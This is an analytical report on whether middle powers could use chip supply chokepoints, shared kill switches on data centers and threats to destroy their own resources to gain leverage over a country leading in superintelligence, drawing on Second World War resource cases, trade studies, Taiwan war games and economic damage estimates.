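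Plan A's switches are easier to accept than Forethought's. Each superpower would get a switch in return for accepting one, and would keep the data centers it had before the deal. The United States would have neither protection if its allies held switches over its existing data centers and gave it none over theirs. Suppose foreign chips are worth 50 units to the United States, an unjustified shutdown would do 1,000 units of damage, and the risk of one is 2 percent a year. Over five years, the risk would be nearly 10 percent and the expected loss about 96 units. That is more than the chips are worth, so the United States would refuse even if it meant to keep its promise. A switch that covered only a tenth of its compute might cut the expected loss to about 10 units and be acceptable, but losing that much compute might not stop it from breaking the promise.

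Who controls the switch affects both the risk of misuse and the credibility of the threat. Cryptographers can split a key among several holders so that it works only if a chosen number of them act together. Suppose seven governments each hold part of a key and decide independently whether to use it. Each is 90 percent likely to respond to a real breach and 1 percent likely, in a given year, to try to use the switch without one.

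| Governments needed to use the switch | Chance that they respond to a real breach | Chance of an unjustified shutdown in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of seven | More than 99.9% | About 7% |
| Any four of seven | 99.7% | About 1 in 3 million |
| All seven | 48% | Practically zero |

Requiring four governments to agree looks by far the best, but their decisions wouldn't be fully independent. A false report of a breach could mislead several of them at once, and Washington could pressure several at once not to respond. After a real breach, the allies would have lost access to American AI anyway, so shutting it down would do less harm to their economies. But they would still risk retaliation from a nuclear power whose armed forces might already be using superintelligence.

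The United States might also secretly remove the switch, since its own engineers would run the data centers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog post defending Plan A, describes chips with cryptographic software that would let either superpower halt their work at any time. The technology might not be ready, so cruder switches might be needed at first. Kokotajlo thinks inspectors could find about 99 percent of the computing power that matters for AI, because it sits in large data centers, and that a secret project on smuggled chips couldn't keep up. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement was less confident and suggested that if someone discovered a very efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments could secretly run it on hidden chips.

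The switch also has to keep working after the leader has superintelligence, when it would be best at finding a way around the switch. Secretly protecting a data center in an exposed place would be harder than secretly disabling a software lock. Forethought mentions space as a possible location, but only the United States, Russia, China and India have destroyed satellites in tests, so most middle powers couldn't carry out the threat. Data centers on the allies' own territory would suit them better.

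### Asking before the leverage is gone

If access and kill switches aren't enough, Forethought would have middle powers demand that American superintelligence refuse to help crush them. The United States might accept giving up the option of conquest, since it could still become as rich as it liked. But to make the promise binding, it would have to be unable to retrain the AI, replace it or destroy the computers it ran on, which would mean permanently handing over a good deal of military and political power. Foreign inspectors would have to judge whether Americans and their other AI systems could ever overpower the AI, which they couldn't determine by examining how a company had trained it. A two-year commitment would be less drastic and might protect middle powers while software was improving so fast that new chips mattered little.

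Forethought warns that middle powers will lose leverage as they wait, because the United States will pull further ahead economically and militarily. It recommends pressing now for openness about how the US government's AI systems should behave. Acting early is hard to reconcile with its plan for kill switches, which it expects middle powers to demand only late, once the world understands what superintelligence could do. By then, the United States may take the demand seriously but may not need its allies enough to agree.

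Asking early has drawbacks too. If the American government expected its allies to demand a switch, it could stockpile chips and speed up its AI programme before they got one. Forethought acknowledges that alerting middle powers to superintelligence could make it arrive sooner.

### Keeping the suppliers together

In *The Future's Not Set*, the Substack writer guywj proposes that middle powers pool their chokepoints to bargain for access to American AI. The Dutch would contribute lithography machines, South Korea memory and Japan chipmaking equipment. guywj argues that the Dutch, acting alone, have gained almost no leverage from their machines because the United States can hurt them in many other ways.

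A coalition of suppliers would mainly help its members withstand retaliation from Washington. It would add much less to the harm they could do, since one missing input can be enough to stop production. Suppose Washington can inflict 100 units of total damage, split equally among the members, and five suppliers would each gain 30 by winning. Each of the five loses 20, so they hold firm. If one leaves, the other four lose 25 each and can still hold firm. If a second leaves, the remaining three lose about 33 each, which is more than they would gain, so they should give up. Washington therefore has to win over only two of the five, perhaps by offering them the access they originally wanted.

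Leicht sees strong incentives to accept such offers. Britain, Japan and South Korea still think they can do well by dealing directly with Washington, and may not want to risk relying on a European-led coalition. When Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for middle-power unity at Davos, he found "willing ears but unwilling governments", according to the Lowy Institute's *Middle powers talk big*. Penalties for leaving would help, but governments would have to agree to them while they were still free to leave. A middle-power coalition would also lack some of the most useful assets. MIRI argues that a coalition that controlled advanced chips, fabs and cloud access could enforce limits on superintelligence without every country's participation, but American companies dominate cloud computing.

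Leicht also estimates that middle powers would need about $500 billion over four years to build their own leading AI, and he expects the cost to rise by at least $100 billion if they wait six months. They would still need American chips, which he suggests they could secure by threatening to limit supplies of chipmaking equipment. guywj would try the bargaining coalition first, because it would be much cheaper and the same alliance could later fund the AI project.

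### Insurance instead of pressure

Other strategies are meant to reduce the damage from being cut off, without threatening the leader. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes four: specialising in part of the supply chain, aligning with a superpower, sharing resources with other countries, and hedging. A hedging country uses several foreign suppliers and builds its own systems only where it most needs independence, as in defence. This requires a lot of technical skill, and Chatham House warns that American, Chinese and European partners may all become suspicious. Specialising is the closest of the four to chips for access, because countries would use what they make well to negotiate long-term guarantees, but it doesn't involve threats to destroy anything or supply a rival.

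Brookings rejects using lithography machines and memory to exert pressure, because this would invite the confrontation that middle powers should avoid. It recommends pooling money, data and computing power, and concentrating on AI for factories, hospitals and power grids. Governments would commit part of their purchasing to the shared systems, and countries that stopped contributing would lose access, which gives members a reason to stay even when nobody is threatening them.

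Washington might object to this too. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to countries that had signed an American statement on AI. The draft said joining Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters couldn't establish whether the department would send it. Brookings says the United States might restrict access to processors or use its security relationships to discourage a middle-power project, and recommends stockpiles and software that can move between suppliers. Stockpiles and portable software would also make a later threat to withhold chips more believable, because the countries making the threat could better withstand the response.

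The protection such insurance offers depends on what the superpowers want from AI. *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (Leicht, AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that if the superpowers mainly want to sell AI, a country with valuable exports can buy what it needs and deal with both. If they treat AI as a weapon and share it only with trusted partners, middle powers will have to choose a patron and make themselves too useful to abandon.

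## Historical cases of states destroying or withholding their own prized resources

Governments threatened to destroy or withhold their most valuable resources long before chips existed. The best-known cases involve iron ore, railway tunnels, oil and cotton. When a government carried out its threat, production and trade figures show how much damage resulted. Cases where the feared invasion never came are harder to judge, because the threat may have prevented it or made no difference. The best evidence in those cases is what the potential invader's leaders were planning and telling each other.

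### Sweden's iron ore

Germany entered the Second World War heavily dependent on Swedish iron ore. Sweden supplied close to 40 percent of Germany's ore in 1940 and about a quarter later in the war, according to figures from the economic historian Martin Fritz reproduced in *Sweden's Foreign Policy Toward Nazi Germany During World War II* (Saxonberg, 1984). Swedish ore was about 60 percent iron, compared with 30 percent for German ore, so using it saved labour. German arms makers also needed low-phosphorus ore, which Germany had to import.

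Gunnar Hägglöf ran the commercial department of Sweden's foreign ministry from 1939 to 1941. In a 1960 article quoted in *Lessons from Small-State Deterrence* (Nickels, 2025), he recalled telling German delegates "several times" that blowing up the power stations the mines relied on would be "the action of a moment". McKinney and Harris cite this threat as the precedent for destroying TSMC's fabs. The threat was well chosen because wrecking a large mine takes time, while a few explosive charges can stop a power station.

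It isn't clear how seriously Sweden prepared to carry it out. Nickels finds no public announcement of any such plan. The ball-bearing maker SKF, whose best products Germany also bought, drew up a plan in April 1943 to destroy its Gothenburg factory but kept quiet about it. The plans to destroy iron mines were less secret. *Swedes Prepare* (1942), a report in New Zealand's Evening Post, cited Scandinavian sources in London as saying that these plans were ready and that Sweden wasn't hiding its defence preparations, though this doesn't show what German leaders believed.

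Germany never invaded Sweden, but Hägglöf gave the threat little credit for that. Saxonberg quotes him attributing Sweden's escape to "the simple fact that Hitler had other plans to pursue". *Justifiable caution* (Gilmour 2025), a study of the military risks Sweden faced, finds no evidence that Germany planned to invade the country in 1940. That February, German planners did propose sending a small force to secure the ore railway. Saxonberg also reproduces a German document that listed the northern mines for occupation, before someone struck Sweden off the list on 1 March. Neither historian connects these decisions to a fear that Swedes would destroy the mines.

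Germany's most serious study of invading Sweden dates from 1943, when a panzer officer named von Schell proposed a fast armoured attack through the centre of the country. But from August the army sent the reserves required for the attack to Denmark, France and Russia. By December his superior in Norway had concluded that an invasion with only two reserve divisions would stall. Germany lacked the troops to invade, regardless of what the Swedes might have done to their power stations.

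Hitler may not have thought the ore was irreplaceable. Nickels cites records of Hitler's private conversation in which he expected occupied Russia to supply an alternative. Hermann Göring, who ran Germany's rearmament plan, took the ore much more seriously and said in 1937 that Germany would secure it at "all costs". But a threat to a resource works only if the person who decides on war cares about that resource, and in Germany that person was Hitler.

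Germany could also buy the ore. Suppose a year's ore costs Germany 10 in coal and other goods (the figures are invented). Capturing the mines intact would then save it at most 10 a year. If the invasion ties up troops worth 20, Germany does better by buying the ore, even if it is sure that the Swedes won't destroy anything. The threat of demolition only makes invasion less attractive still. China, by contrast, can't buy the most advanced chips because of American export controls.

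Sweden made other concessions to stay independent. It let German troops cross its territory to and from Norway, and in 1941 it let a whole division cross to Finland. Golson argues in *The economics of neutrality* that neutral countries survived by offering economic concessions to make up for their military weakness. Prime Minister Per Albin Hansson reportedly admitted in 1942 that Sweden couldn't have resisted extreme German demands during the first two years of the war. If Sweden had had strong leverage over Germany, it would presumably have felt safer.

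The ore was also a danger to Sweden because it attracted Germany's enemies. Gilmour recounts that in April 1939 a British diplomat casually told a Swedish negotiator, "I'm afraid that we have to destroy your mines." In early 1940 Britain and France planned to land in Norway and advance to the Swedish mines under the pretext of helping Finland against the Soviet Union. A later version of the plan involved as many as 150,000 troops, but Germany reached Norway first. German military intelligence also planned to sabotage the mines if the Allies landed. Sweden couldn't have deterred any of these plans by threatening to destroy the mines, because an enemy trying to keep the ore from someone else would welcome their destruction.

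### Switzerland's Alpine tunnels

Switzerland controlled a route that Germany and Italy needed. Italy got much of its coal from Germany by rail, and more of it went through the Swiss tunnels than over the Brenner Pass, which the Axis controlled. In June 1940, as German troops entered Paris, the retailer and politician Gottlieb Duttweiler wrote to General Henri Guisan, Switzerland's military commander, proposing to prepare the 15-kilometre Gotthard tunnel for demolition along its whole length. According to his figures, quoted in the Tages-Anzeiger's *«In seiner ganzen Länge sprengen»* (2016), the Gotthard carried an average of 26 coal trains, each with about 50 wagons of 15 tonnes. This was probably a daily average, which would come to 19,500 tonnes a day, about four times what he thought the Brenner could carry.

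Duttweiler meant the explosives only as a threat and didn't want them kept completely secret. Karl Kobelt, soon to be a government minister, had suggested something similar a few days earlier. He thought weeks or months of repairs would be a strong argument against invading.

Guisan disagreed because he thought the Axis powers valued Switzerland as a transit country and wanted its railways intact, so preparing to destroy them might lead Germany and Italy to threaten an invasion. Buying and placing the explosives would also have taken about two years and cost 59 million francs (roughly half a billion today), and Britain refused to supply them. The army dropped the project.

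Berlin seems to have believed the threat even though there were no explosives in the tunnel. Ernst von Weizsäcker, the top official in the German foreign ministry, told his minister that the Swiss couldn't seriously resist an attack but would "probably" blow up the Gotthard and Simplon tunnels. The Tages-Anzeiger credits Duttweiler for this view, but Weizsäcker had been Germany's envoy in Bern for several years and may have reached it himself. This is the best evidence in any of these cases that a threat to destroy one's own resource can be credible, though it doesn't show that the threat influenced Hitler.

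The Swiss later planned to demolish the tunnels. Guisan withdrew most of his army to a mountain redoubt around the Gotthard and Simplon. His troops were to blow up both tunnels if the Axis attacked, according to *The Swiss “War”*, a 1945 newspaper account. The redoubt addressed a weakness in Duttweiler's idea, because an invader would have had to fight through the mountains before reaching the tunnels. In March 1943 Guisan privately warned Walter Schellenberg, a senior German intelligence officer, that his army would destroy the Alpine railways if Germany invaded. Nickels can't establish whether the warning reached Schellenberg's superiors.

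German planners sought to counter the risk of demolition by moving faster. The first draft of their attack plan, from the summer of 1940, called for surprise attacks from several directions to keep the Swiss from retreating to the mountains and to protect the arms factories at Solothurn and Oerlikon from destruction. A threat to destroy something valuable can therefore change how an enemy attacks without preventing the attack.

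Farquet (2022), in *Neutral Switzerland, Summer 1940*, attributes Switzerland's survival mainly to things outside its control, including German strategy, the terrain and Italy's hesitation. He thinks Swiss policy had only a marginal influence, but he counts the transit route among the main causes from June 1940 onwards. That supports Guisan's original view that the tunnels protected Switzerland because they were working. The same reasoning underlies the silicon shield, the idea that Taiwan's working chip factories protect it.

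In 1945, retreating German forces planned to blow up the Simplon tunnel, but Italian partisans burned the explosives at Varzo, on the Italian side, before anyone could use them (Swiss National Museum, *Wehrmacht planned to dynamite Simplon Tunnel*, 2020). People who expect to live beside a resource after a war have a strong reason to save it. A government that wired its chip factories with explosives would have to worry that the engineers who work there might interfere for the same reason.

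### Oil in Romania and the Dutch East Indies

After Germany and the Soviet Union signed their pact in 1939, King Carol of Romania let Berlin know through an intermediary that he would destroy his country's oil fields if the Axis invaded. Nickels says Carol weakened the threat by sending conflicting messages. In September 1940 General Ion Antonescu overthrew him, and two months later Romania joined the Axis. Germany got the oil without conquering the country. A plan to destroy the fabs if an enemy lands likewise wouldn't cover a coup, or a government friendly to the enemy that came to power without an invasion.

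In the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, the owners did carry out the threat. Japan had bought most of its oil from the United States until Washington cut it off in the summer of 1941, and the British and Dutch followed. Japan had enough oil in reserve for perhaps two years. Its leaders could give up their conquests in China, as Washington demanded, or seize the nearest large oil fields, which were in the Indies, while they still had fuel to fight with. The embargo hurt Japan as intended, but it also led Japan to attack and seize the fields.

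Japan expected the Dutch to wreck the oil fields in the Dutch East Indies, so it sent drilling crews and equipment in behind its troops. Dutch engineers set fire to wells on Tarakan, an island off Borneo, in January 1942. At Balikpapan, the Japanese warned that they would kill the defenders if they destroyed the installations. The Dutch destroyed them anyway, and the Japanese killed dozens of prisoners in revenge. In February, Japanese paratroopers landed near Palembang, on Sumatra, and took one of the two big refineries there largely intact.

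The US Strategic Bombing Survey's postwar study of Japan's war economy recorded how quickly production recovered in the southern oil fields Japan had captured, most of them in the East Indies.

| Year | Crude oil produced (million barrels) | Share of 1940 output | Oil shipped to Japan (million barrels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 65.1 | 100% | — |
| 1942 | 25.9 | 40% | 10.5 |
| 1943 | 49.6 | 76% | 14.5 |
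| 1944 | 36.9 | 57% | 5.0 |

Japan lost about 55 million barrels in 1942 and 1943, or ten months' output, compared with production at the 1940 rate. The demolitions caused only part of this loss, because Japan didn't control all the fields until the spring of 1942 and battle damage also reduced output. Japanese planners had expected very little oil in the first year, so the recovery was better than they had planned for.

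American submarines and aircraft did much more lasting harm by sinking the tankers that carried the oil. Shipments to Japan fell by about two-thirds between 1943 and 1944, while production fell by only a quarter. Once the fields were working again, the Allies could keep the oil from Japan only by continuing to fight.

The East Indies case is discouraging as a test of deterrence. The Dutch threat was credible, but Japan attacked anyway because it had no other way to get enough oil. The Dutch carried out the threat at great personal risk, and this had some military value because it deprived Japan of some oil when it badly needed fuel.

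### The secret plans for Middle Eastern oil

In January 1949 President Truman approved NSC 26/2, a National Security Council directive to keep the Soviet Union from getting Middle Eastern oil. If the Soviet Union invaded, American and British oil company staff would blow up refineries and other installations and plug the wells. The British government and the companies helped with the planning, and the United States moved explosives to the region, all without telling the host governments.

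The planners wanted to use the oil again after driving the Soviet army out, so they preferred plugging wells to ruining them. They also considered contaminating the oil fields with radioactive material, but rejected this as impractical in 1950 because an invader could force local people to enter the contaminated area and open the wells.

Washington could have carried out this plan more easily than Saudi Arabia could, because it wouldn't have had to live off Saudi oil revenue after a Soviet conquest. But it needed its own people in the country. When Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951, the British staff, who were best placed to destroy the installations there, left.

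The plan does little to explain why the Soviet Union never invaded the Gulf, because a secret plan deters only if the enemy's spies find out about it. The planners accepted this because they were preparing to fight a war, and telling the host governments could have turned them against the companies. Washington would face the same choice with a plan to destroy TSMC's fabs. It could keep the plan secret and lose most of the deterrent effect, or announce it and quarrel with Taiwan.

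### The Confederacy's cotton

The clearest case of withholding comes from the American Civil War. In 1861 the Southern states that had left the Union grew roughly three-quarters of the world's cotton, according to an essay in Ketagalan Media (2026), a magazine about Taiwan. Britain's textile mills depended on it. Southern leaders expected a cotton shortage to force Britain and France to recognise the Confederacy and perhaps fight for it, or at least break the Union's naval blockade.

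The Confederate Congress never formally banned cotton exports. Planters, merchants and local committees withheld the cotton themselves, and planters later burned a good deal of it. The threat was credible because many Southerners were visibly giving up their own income to carry it out. But they also missed their best chance to sell. The Union blockade was still weak in 1861, when the Confederacy could have exported cotton to pay for weapons. By the time it wanted to, the blockade was much tighter.

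The Confederate cotton embargo took a long time to hurt Britain. Most of the large 1860 crop had already left Southern ports, so Britain still received about 1.8 million bales of American cotton in 1861, compared with about 2.6 million the year before. Mills also held stocks of raw cotton and unsold cloth. In 1862 American deliveries fell to about 70,000 bales. Hardship in Lancashire, the centre of the industry, peaked that winter, about a year and a half after the embargo began, when almost half a million people in the cotton districts were living on relief.

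Other suppliers helped less than is usually claimed. India's share of British cotton imports rose from about 16 percent in 1860 to about 75 percent in 1862, mainly because total imports had shrunk. Indian deliveries grew from about 560,000 to 1.07 million bales, an increase that replaced only a fifth of the 2.5 million bales lost from America, and Indian cotton was harder to spin. Egypt and Brazil also exported more, but Britain got through 1862 mostly by using up stocks and putting up with unemployment.

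The Confederacy was right that Britain couldn't quickly replace its cotton, but it misjudged how Britain would respond. Intervention probably meant war with the Union, which could attack Canada and British shipping, and that would have been far worse for Britain than idle mills. In the autumn of 1862, with the shortage near its worst, the British cabinet discussed offering to mediate and decided against it. Ketagalan Media also points to President Lincoln's Emancipation Proclamation, which turned the war into one against slavery and made it politically much harder for Britain to side with the South.

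The cotton embargo could hurt Britain badly and still fail, because intervening could hurt it more. If the shortage did Britain 40 units of harm, and intervening would restore the cotton but start a war with the Union that did 100, Britain would do better to put up with the shortage. That would still be true if the embargo were twice as painful and the shortage did 80. A middle power that withholds chips to make an AI leader give up its lead has the same problem, because the leader may lose even more by giving in.

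### Comparing the cases

| Case | Credibility | Repair or replacement | Stocks and substitutes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish ore, 1939–45 | Plausible, but Berlin's view is unclear | Unknown, since nobody destroyed the mines | Domestic and French ore; Hitler also expected Russian ore | No invasion, mostly for other reasons |
| Swiss tunnels, 1940–45 | A senior German official believed it | Weeks or months, by one Swiss estimate | The Brenner Pass, with about a quarter of the Gotthard's capacity | No invasion, mostly for other reasons |
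| East Indies oil, 1942 | High, and the Dutch carried it out | About three-quarters of output restored in the second year | Perhaps two years of Japanese reserves | Japan invaded anyway |
| Middle Eastern oil, from 1949 | None as a deterrent while secret | Plugged wells could be reopened | Soviet domestic oil | No invasion, but no sign that the plan mattered |
| Confederate cotton, 1861–65 | High, and Southerners carried it out | Indian growth replaced a fifth of the loss by 1862 | Large stocks in 1861 | Britain stayed out of the war |

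Credibility did not decide these cases. The two threats that were demonstrably carried out both failed, because Japan and Britain each thought giving way would be worse than losing the resource. Sweden and Switzerland avoided invasion while their resources were still flowing to Germany, though it also helped that Germany had more urgent targets. Five cases are too few to support a general law, and historians are more likely to remember threats that came before a famous war. But these cases give little support to the idea that making a threat automatic or public is enough to make it work.

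Nickels is more hopeful about public commitments. He argues that Sweden missed an opportunity by not announcing that it would destroy its power stations and ball-bearing factories. An announcement might have swayed German generals, but he doubts that it would have stopped Hitler. It could also have encouraged a surprise attack like the one German planners designed for Switzerland.

### How chip factories differ

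Fabs should be much harder to restore than mines or oil wells. When the Dutch wrecked their wells in the East Indies, the oil stayed in the ground, and Japan had engineers who knew how to drill for it. Almost all of a fab's value is in its machines and in what its workers know, and China couldn't replace destroyed EUV machines without ASML. The damage from burning a fab would therefore probably last years longer than the damage to the Dutch wells. But this dependence on ASML also makes an intact fab less valuable to capture than an intact oil well.

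Germany captured Czechoslovakia's Škoda arms works intact in March 1939, along with nearly 300 good tanks, and the factory later produced an effective tank destroyer. But Nickels thinks Škoda's real advantage was a skilled workforce that was willing to innovate in a free society, and that this was worth less under occupation. If so, a chip fab probably depends even more on its workforce and would lose more under occupation, because small mistakes can ruin a whole batch of chips.

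Fabs are also easier to disable than most of the older targets. The Swiss would have needed two years to prepare a single tunnel for demolition. Nickels considers small, specialised plants such as SKF's better suited to self-destruction than oil fields or a sprawling arms works. TSMC's fabs are enormous, but minor damage to their most delicate machines could stop production.

Taiwan's chip output would be much harder to replace quickly than cotton was, because a new fab needs years of construction, scarce machines and trained staff, while new cotton suppliers needed land, seed and a growing season. Ketagalan Media agrees that chips would take longer to replace, but warns that governments can shorten the wait by spending heavily on alternatives.

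Withholding chips is in one respect a weaker threat than withholding oil or cotton, because installed chips keep running after deliveries stop. Stockpiling them therefore does more than postpone a shortage. An oil embargo could halt an army, while a chip embargo would mainly keep the buyer from adding computing power.

Chips are also much easier to smuggle than iron ore. Britain had no safe sea route to Sweden after Germany occupied Norway, but it still got Swedish ball bearings by fast aircraft, blockade-running ships and diplomatic pouches. Nobody could have supplied a steel industry with ore that way. A crate of AI processors is worth far more than a crate of ball bearings, so smugglers have a stronger reason to try. They would still struggle to supply a large data center.

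## Trade data, war games and cost estimates on whether chips protect Taiwan

China didn't invade Taiwan in the decades before the island became the world's main maker of advanced chips, so the fact that it hasn't invaded since is weak evidence for the silicon shield. Researchers have looked for better evidence in the history of trade and conflict, war games, and models of what a war would do to each country's economy.

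### Whether trading partners fight less

Studies of whether trade prevents war have produced conflicting results, and *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* (2014) reviews several of them. Oneal and Russett (1999), who also considered countries' proximity to each other, found that trade significantly reduces conflict. Barbieri studied 1870 to 1938 and found that moderate economic ties may go with fewer military conflicts, but very close ties sometimes go with more. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig studied 1950 to 2000 and found that two countries were less likely to enter a military dispute when they traded more with each other, but more likely to when one of them traded more with other countries. A country with many other trading partners probably loses less by fighting any one of them.

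A newer paper by Feng, Huang, Li and Meissner estimates that doubling the trade between two countries cuts their probability of military conflict by roughly 30 percent. *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls this a major step forward in measurement. If two countries had a 2 percent chance of conflict each year (an invented figure), doubling their trade would lower it to 1.4 percent. Over twenty years, the risk would fall from about one in three to one in four, which would be a valuable reduction but not enough protection on its own.

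The value of trade is also a poor measure of dependence on chips. Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, argue that what countries trade matters more than how much. In their example, a country that exports $10 billion of ordinary steel is more vulnerable than one that exports $1 billion of lithography optics, because customers can buy steel elsewhere. Russia found other buyers for its energy after invading Ukraine in 2022, so its large trade with Europe restrained it less than many had hoped.

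Pham and Scholten build on two older theories. Stephen Brooks argued that conquest yields less once companies spread production across many countries, since an invader captures only one part of the process. Dale Copeland argued that trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect it to continue. A government that depends heavily on imports and expects to lose them may decide to fight sooner. Japan's seizure of the East Indies after the American oil embargo fits Copeland's theory. Since the export controls of October 2022, China has had good reason to expect less access to chips.

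The danger that Copeland describes is more limited for chips, for the reason Brooks gives. Japan could solve its problem by capturing oil fields, at least until submarines sank the tankers, but China couldn't solve its own by capturing TSMC's fabs, because the most advanced production lines need Dutch machines with German optics and light sources, Japanese chemicals and mostly American design software. Pham and Scholten call this network a "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation of locked shields. They think it deters an invasion better than the fabs alone could. They say the fabs would be a reason to invade if TSMC could make advanced chips without foreign inputs.

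The network may protect Taiwan even better than the Roman comparison suggests, because a captured fab stops if just one essential supplier refuses to serve it, whereas a gap in a wall of shields endangers everyone behind it. Suppose five countries each control an input that China can't replace, and each independently has a 50 percent chance of cutting off a captured fab. The chance that at least one does so is about 97 percent. A coalition that wants to restrain an AI leader is in the opposite position, because its members need one another's support against retaliation.

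As with burning the fabs, making them useless deters only an invader who wants them. Any other invader would care about losing its own supplies, and export controls have already cut China off from some of the most important ones. China could still lose less advanced equipment, maintenance, software and the chips it is allowed to buy. Pham and Scholten share McKinney and Harris's worry that cutting off supplies in peacetime leaves less to threaten later, and they recommend narrower controls with clear conditions for lifting them.

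### What their study can establish

Their evidence comes from *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), published in the *Review of International Political Economy*. The study uses qualitative comparative analysis to examine international crises and whether they escalated. Researchers using this method record which conditions each case meets, such as whether the two sides share a complex supply chain, and then look for combinations of conditions that regularly go with an outcome. The study concludes that complex supply chains generally promote peace, and it includes a case study of chips in relations between Taipei, Beijing and Washington.

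Unlike the paper by Feng and colleagues, this kind of analysis doesn't estimate how much a chokepoint lowers the risk of war. The usual measure is consistency, the share of cases with a given combination of conditions that have the expected outcome. Suppose 18 of 20 crises between countries with shared supply chains ended without escalation. The consistency would be 90 percent, which sounds impressive. But if 85 percent of all other crises also ended without escalation, shared supply chains would have made little difference. (These numbers are invented.)

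The study looks only at crises, so it will understate the effect of chokepoints if they keep some countries from getting into a crisis at all. It may also overstate the effect, because countries with complex supply chains tend to be rich and often have allies in common, which may keep the peace without any help from trade. Taiwan is also an unusual case, since few governments regard a major supplier as part of their own territory. The study gives decent support to the idea that hard-to-replace goods restrain states more than ordinary goods do, but how much they restrain Beijing remains a matter of judgement.

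### War games that begin after China has decided

The best-known war games about Taiwan start with a Chinese invasion, so they don't test whether the silicon shield would deter one. CSIS's *The First Battle of the Next War* describes a game of this kind that researchers ran 24 times. In most runs, the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion, but they lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of troops, and the fighting devastated Taiwan's economy. The game can still show what an attack might do to the fabs.

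Another CSIS project, *Lights Out?* (Cancian and colleagues, 2025), ran 26 games about a blockade in 2028 and again assumed China's decision to impose it. In 21 games the researchers fixed how far each side could escalate, from coast guard crews boarding merchant ships to missile strikes on the Chinese mainland. In the other five the players chose how far to escalate, and two of those games ended in general war.

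These games do provide useful information about the fabs, because Taiwan imports nearly all its energy. Natural gas ran out after about ten days in every scenario. Without new deliveries, coal lasted seven weeks and oil lasted twenty. Electricity might fall to 20 percent of normal, a level that would stop all manufacturing, including chipmaking, according to Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025).

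A tight blockade would therefore shut the fabs without explosives or an order from Taipei. Beijing has no reason to doubt this damage, though it might doubt a threat by Taiwan to burn its own factories. But China would also control when the damage ended, because it could lift the blockade whenever it got what it wanted. It could then use the shutdown to put pressure on every country that needed the chips.

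### When the protector needs the chips

*Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* (Martin, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) describes a RAND exercise with participants from Congress, the executive branch and industries that use chips. Both scenarios began with China imposing a quarantine on Taiwan, controlling traffic to and from the island. Taiwan accepted unification peacefully in one scenario and resisted in the other, where the supply of the most advanced chips almost disappeared.

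After the peaceful takeover, industry players wanted to keep buying from TSMC under Chinese control. They worried more about hasty American restrictions than about the company's new owners. Government players wanted strong, immediate action, but nothing they proposed would have made the United States less dependent in the near term. When Taiwan resisted, the two groups began to agree, and industry asked the government to decide who should get the remaining chips. Most players hadn't realised how long new fabs would take to build. Some suggested stockpiling or recycling chips, which the researchers thought unlikely to help.

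The exercise excluded war by design, so the United States could either abandon Taiwan or support it and accept an economic depression. Nobody liked either option. Martin and colleagues conclude that whoever can best withstand the loss of Taiwan's chips has the advantage, and that the United States did not gain it in either scenario.

Dependence on Taiwan's chips might lead Washington to press Taiwan to give in so that shipments resume, rather than send forces to its rescue as Addison's silicon shield theory predicted. Martin and colleagues therefore want TSMC to move some production abroad, because they think the United States and its allies would support Taiwan more willingly if they had less to lose. Pham and Scholten fear that the United States would see less reason to defend Taiwan if it had enough chips of its own. They would accept a TSMC fab in Arizona but not an attempt to move the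 whole supply chain to the United States.

The RAND exercise can't resolve this, because it excluded the military rescue that Addison predicted. Its players might have chosen to fight if the rules had let them. But it shows that people with relevant jobs can regard the loss of chips as a reason to settle. How a crisis starts probably determines whether dependence on chips pushes a president to fight or settle. A president would find a settlement much harder to defend at home after missile strikes on Taiwanese cities than after a customs inspection.

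### A game about the fabs themselves

The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, modelled the chip industry more closely. Its report *When the Chips Are Down* (2022) describes a game from April 2021 in which 30 participants formed American, Chinese and Taiwanese teams. The scenario began in January 2025, when corrupted software stopped production at three TSMC plants for two months. Nobody knew whether it was an accident or an attack. Over four moves, each representing a year, the teams could use diplomacy, economic pressure, cyberattacks and other means to gain the advantage.

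The organisers tracked chip output and demand, chip companies' finances, each country's technology level and public opinion. Their model also gave extra weight to ASML and Japanese photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals that fabs use to print circuits. A Chinese team could, for example, launch a cyberattack on the air filters at a particular TSMC plant to stop it making the newest chips. One finding was that Taiwan wants to keep its dominant position in the industry, as the silicon shield theory would predict.

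But the game was about how China might gain control of the industry without a war, so it didn't test whether chips prevent one. CNAS ran it only once and warns that a single game shows just one possible future. Exercises from November 2025 had other subjects. "Energy Siege" (FDD, 2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, examined how China might cut off Taiwan's energy through cyberattacks and administrative measures. Szatkowski and Manea (2025), at a research centre in Brussels, studied what European governments would do in a Taiwan crisis if Russia put pressure on Europe at the same time.

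A war game could test deterrence directly by giving many teams playing China the same crisis, telling half of them that the world still depends on Taiwan's fabs and the other half that production has moved elsewhere, and counting how many in each half attack. Even then, the results would show only how the players think, because someone playing Xi Jinping doesn't risk losing power or face generals and officials who have worked towards unification for decades.

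### What a war or blockade might do to each economy

In the most detailed public estimate, Bloomberg Economics (2026) puts the damage from a US-China war over Taiwan at about $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6 percent of world output. This is more than the world lost in the 2007–09 financial crisis or the Covid pandemic. Bloomberg also modelled a full blockade and a milder rise in tensions, and considers the milder rise the most likely of its five scenarios.

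| Loss of GDP in the first year | War | Blockade | Higher tensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 40% (assumed) | 12.5% | — |
| South Korea | 23% | — | — |
| Japan | 14.7% | — | — |
| China | 11% | 8.9% | 0.6% |
| European Union | 10.9% | — | — |
| India | 8% | — | — |
| United States | 6.6% | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| United Kingdom | 6.1% | — | — |
| World | 9.6% | 5.3% | 0.2% |

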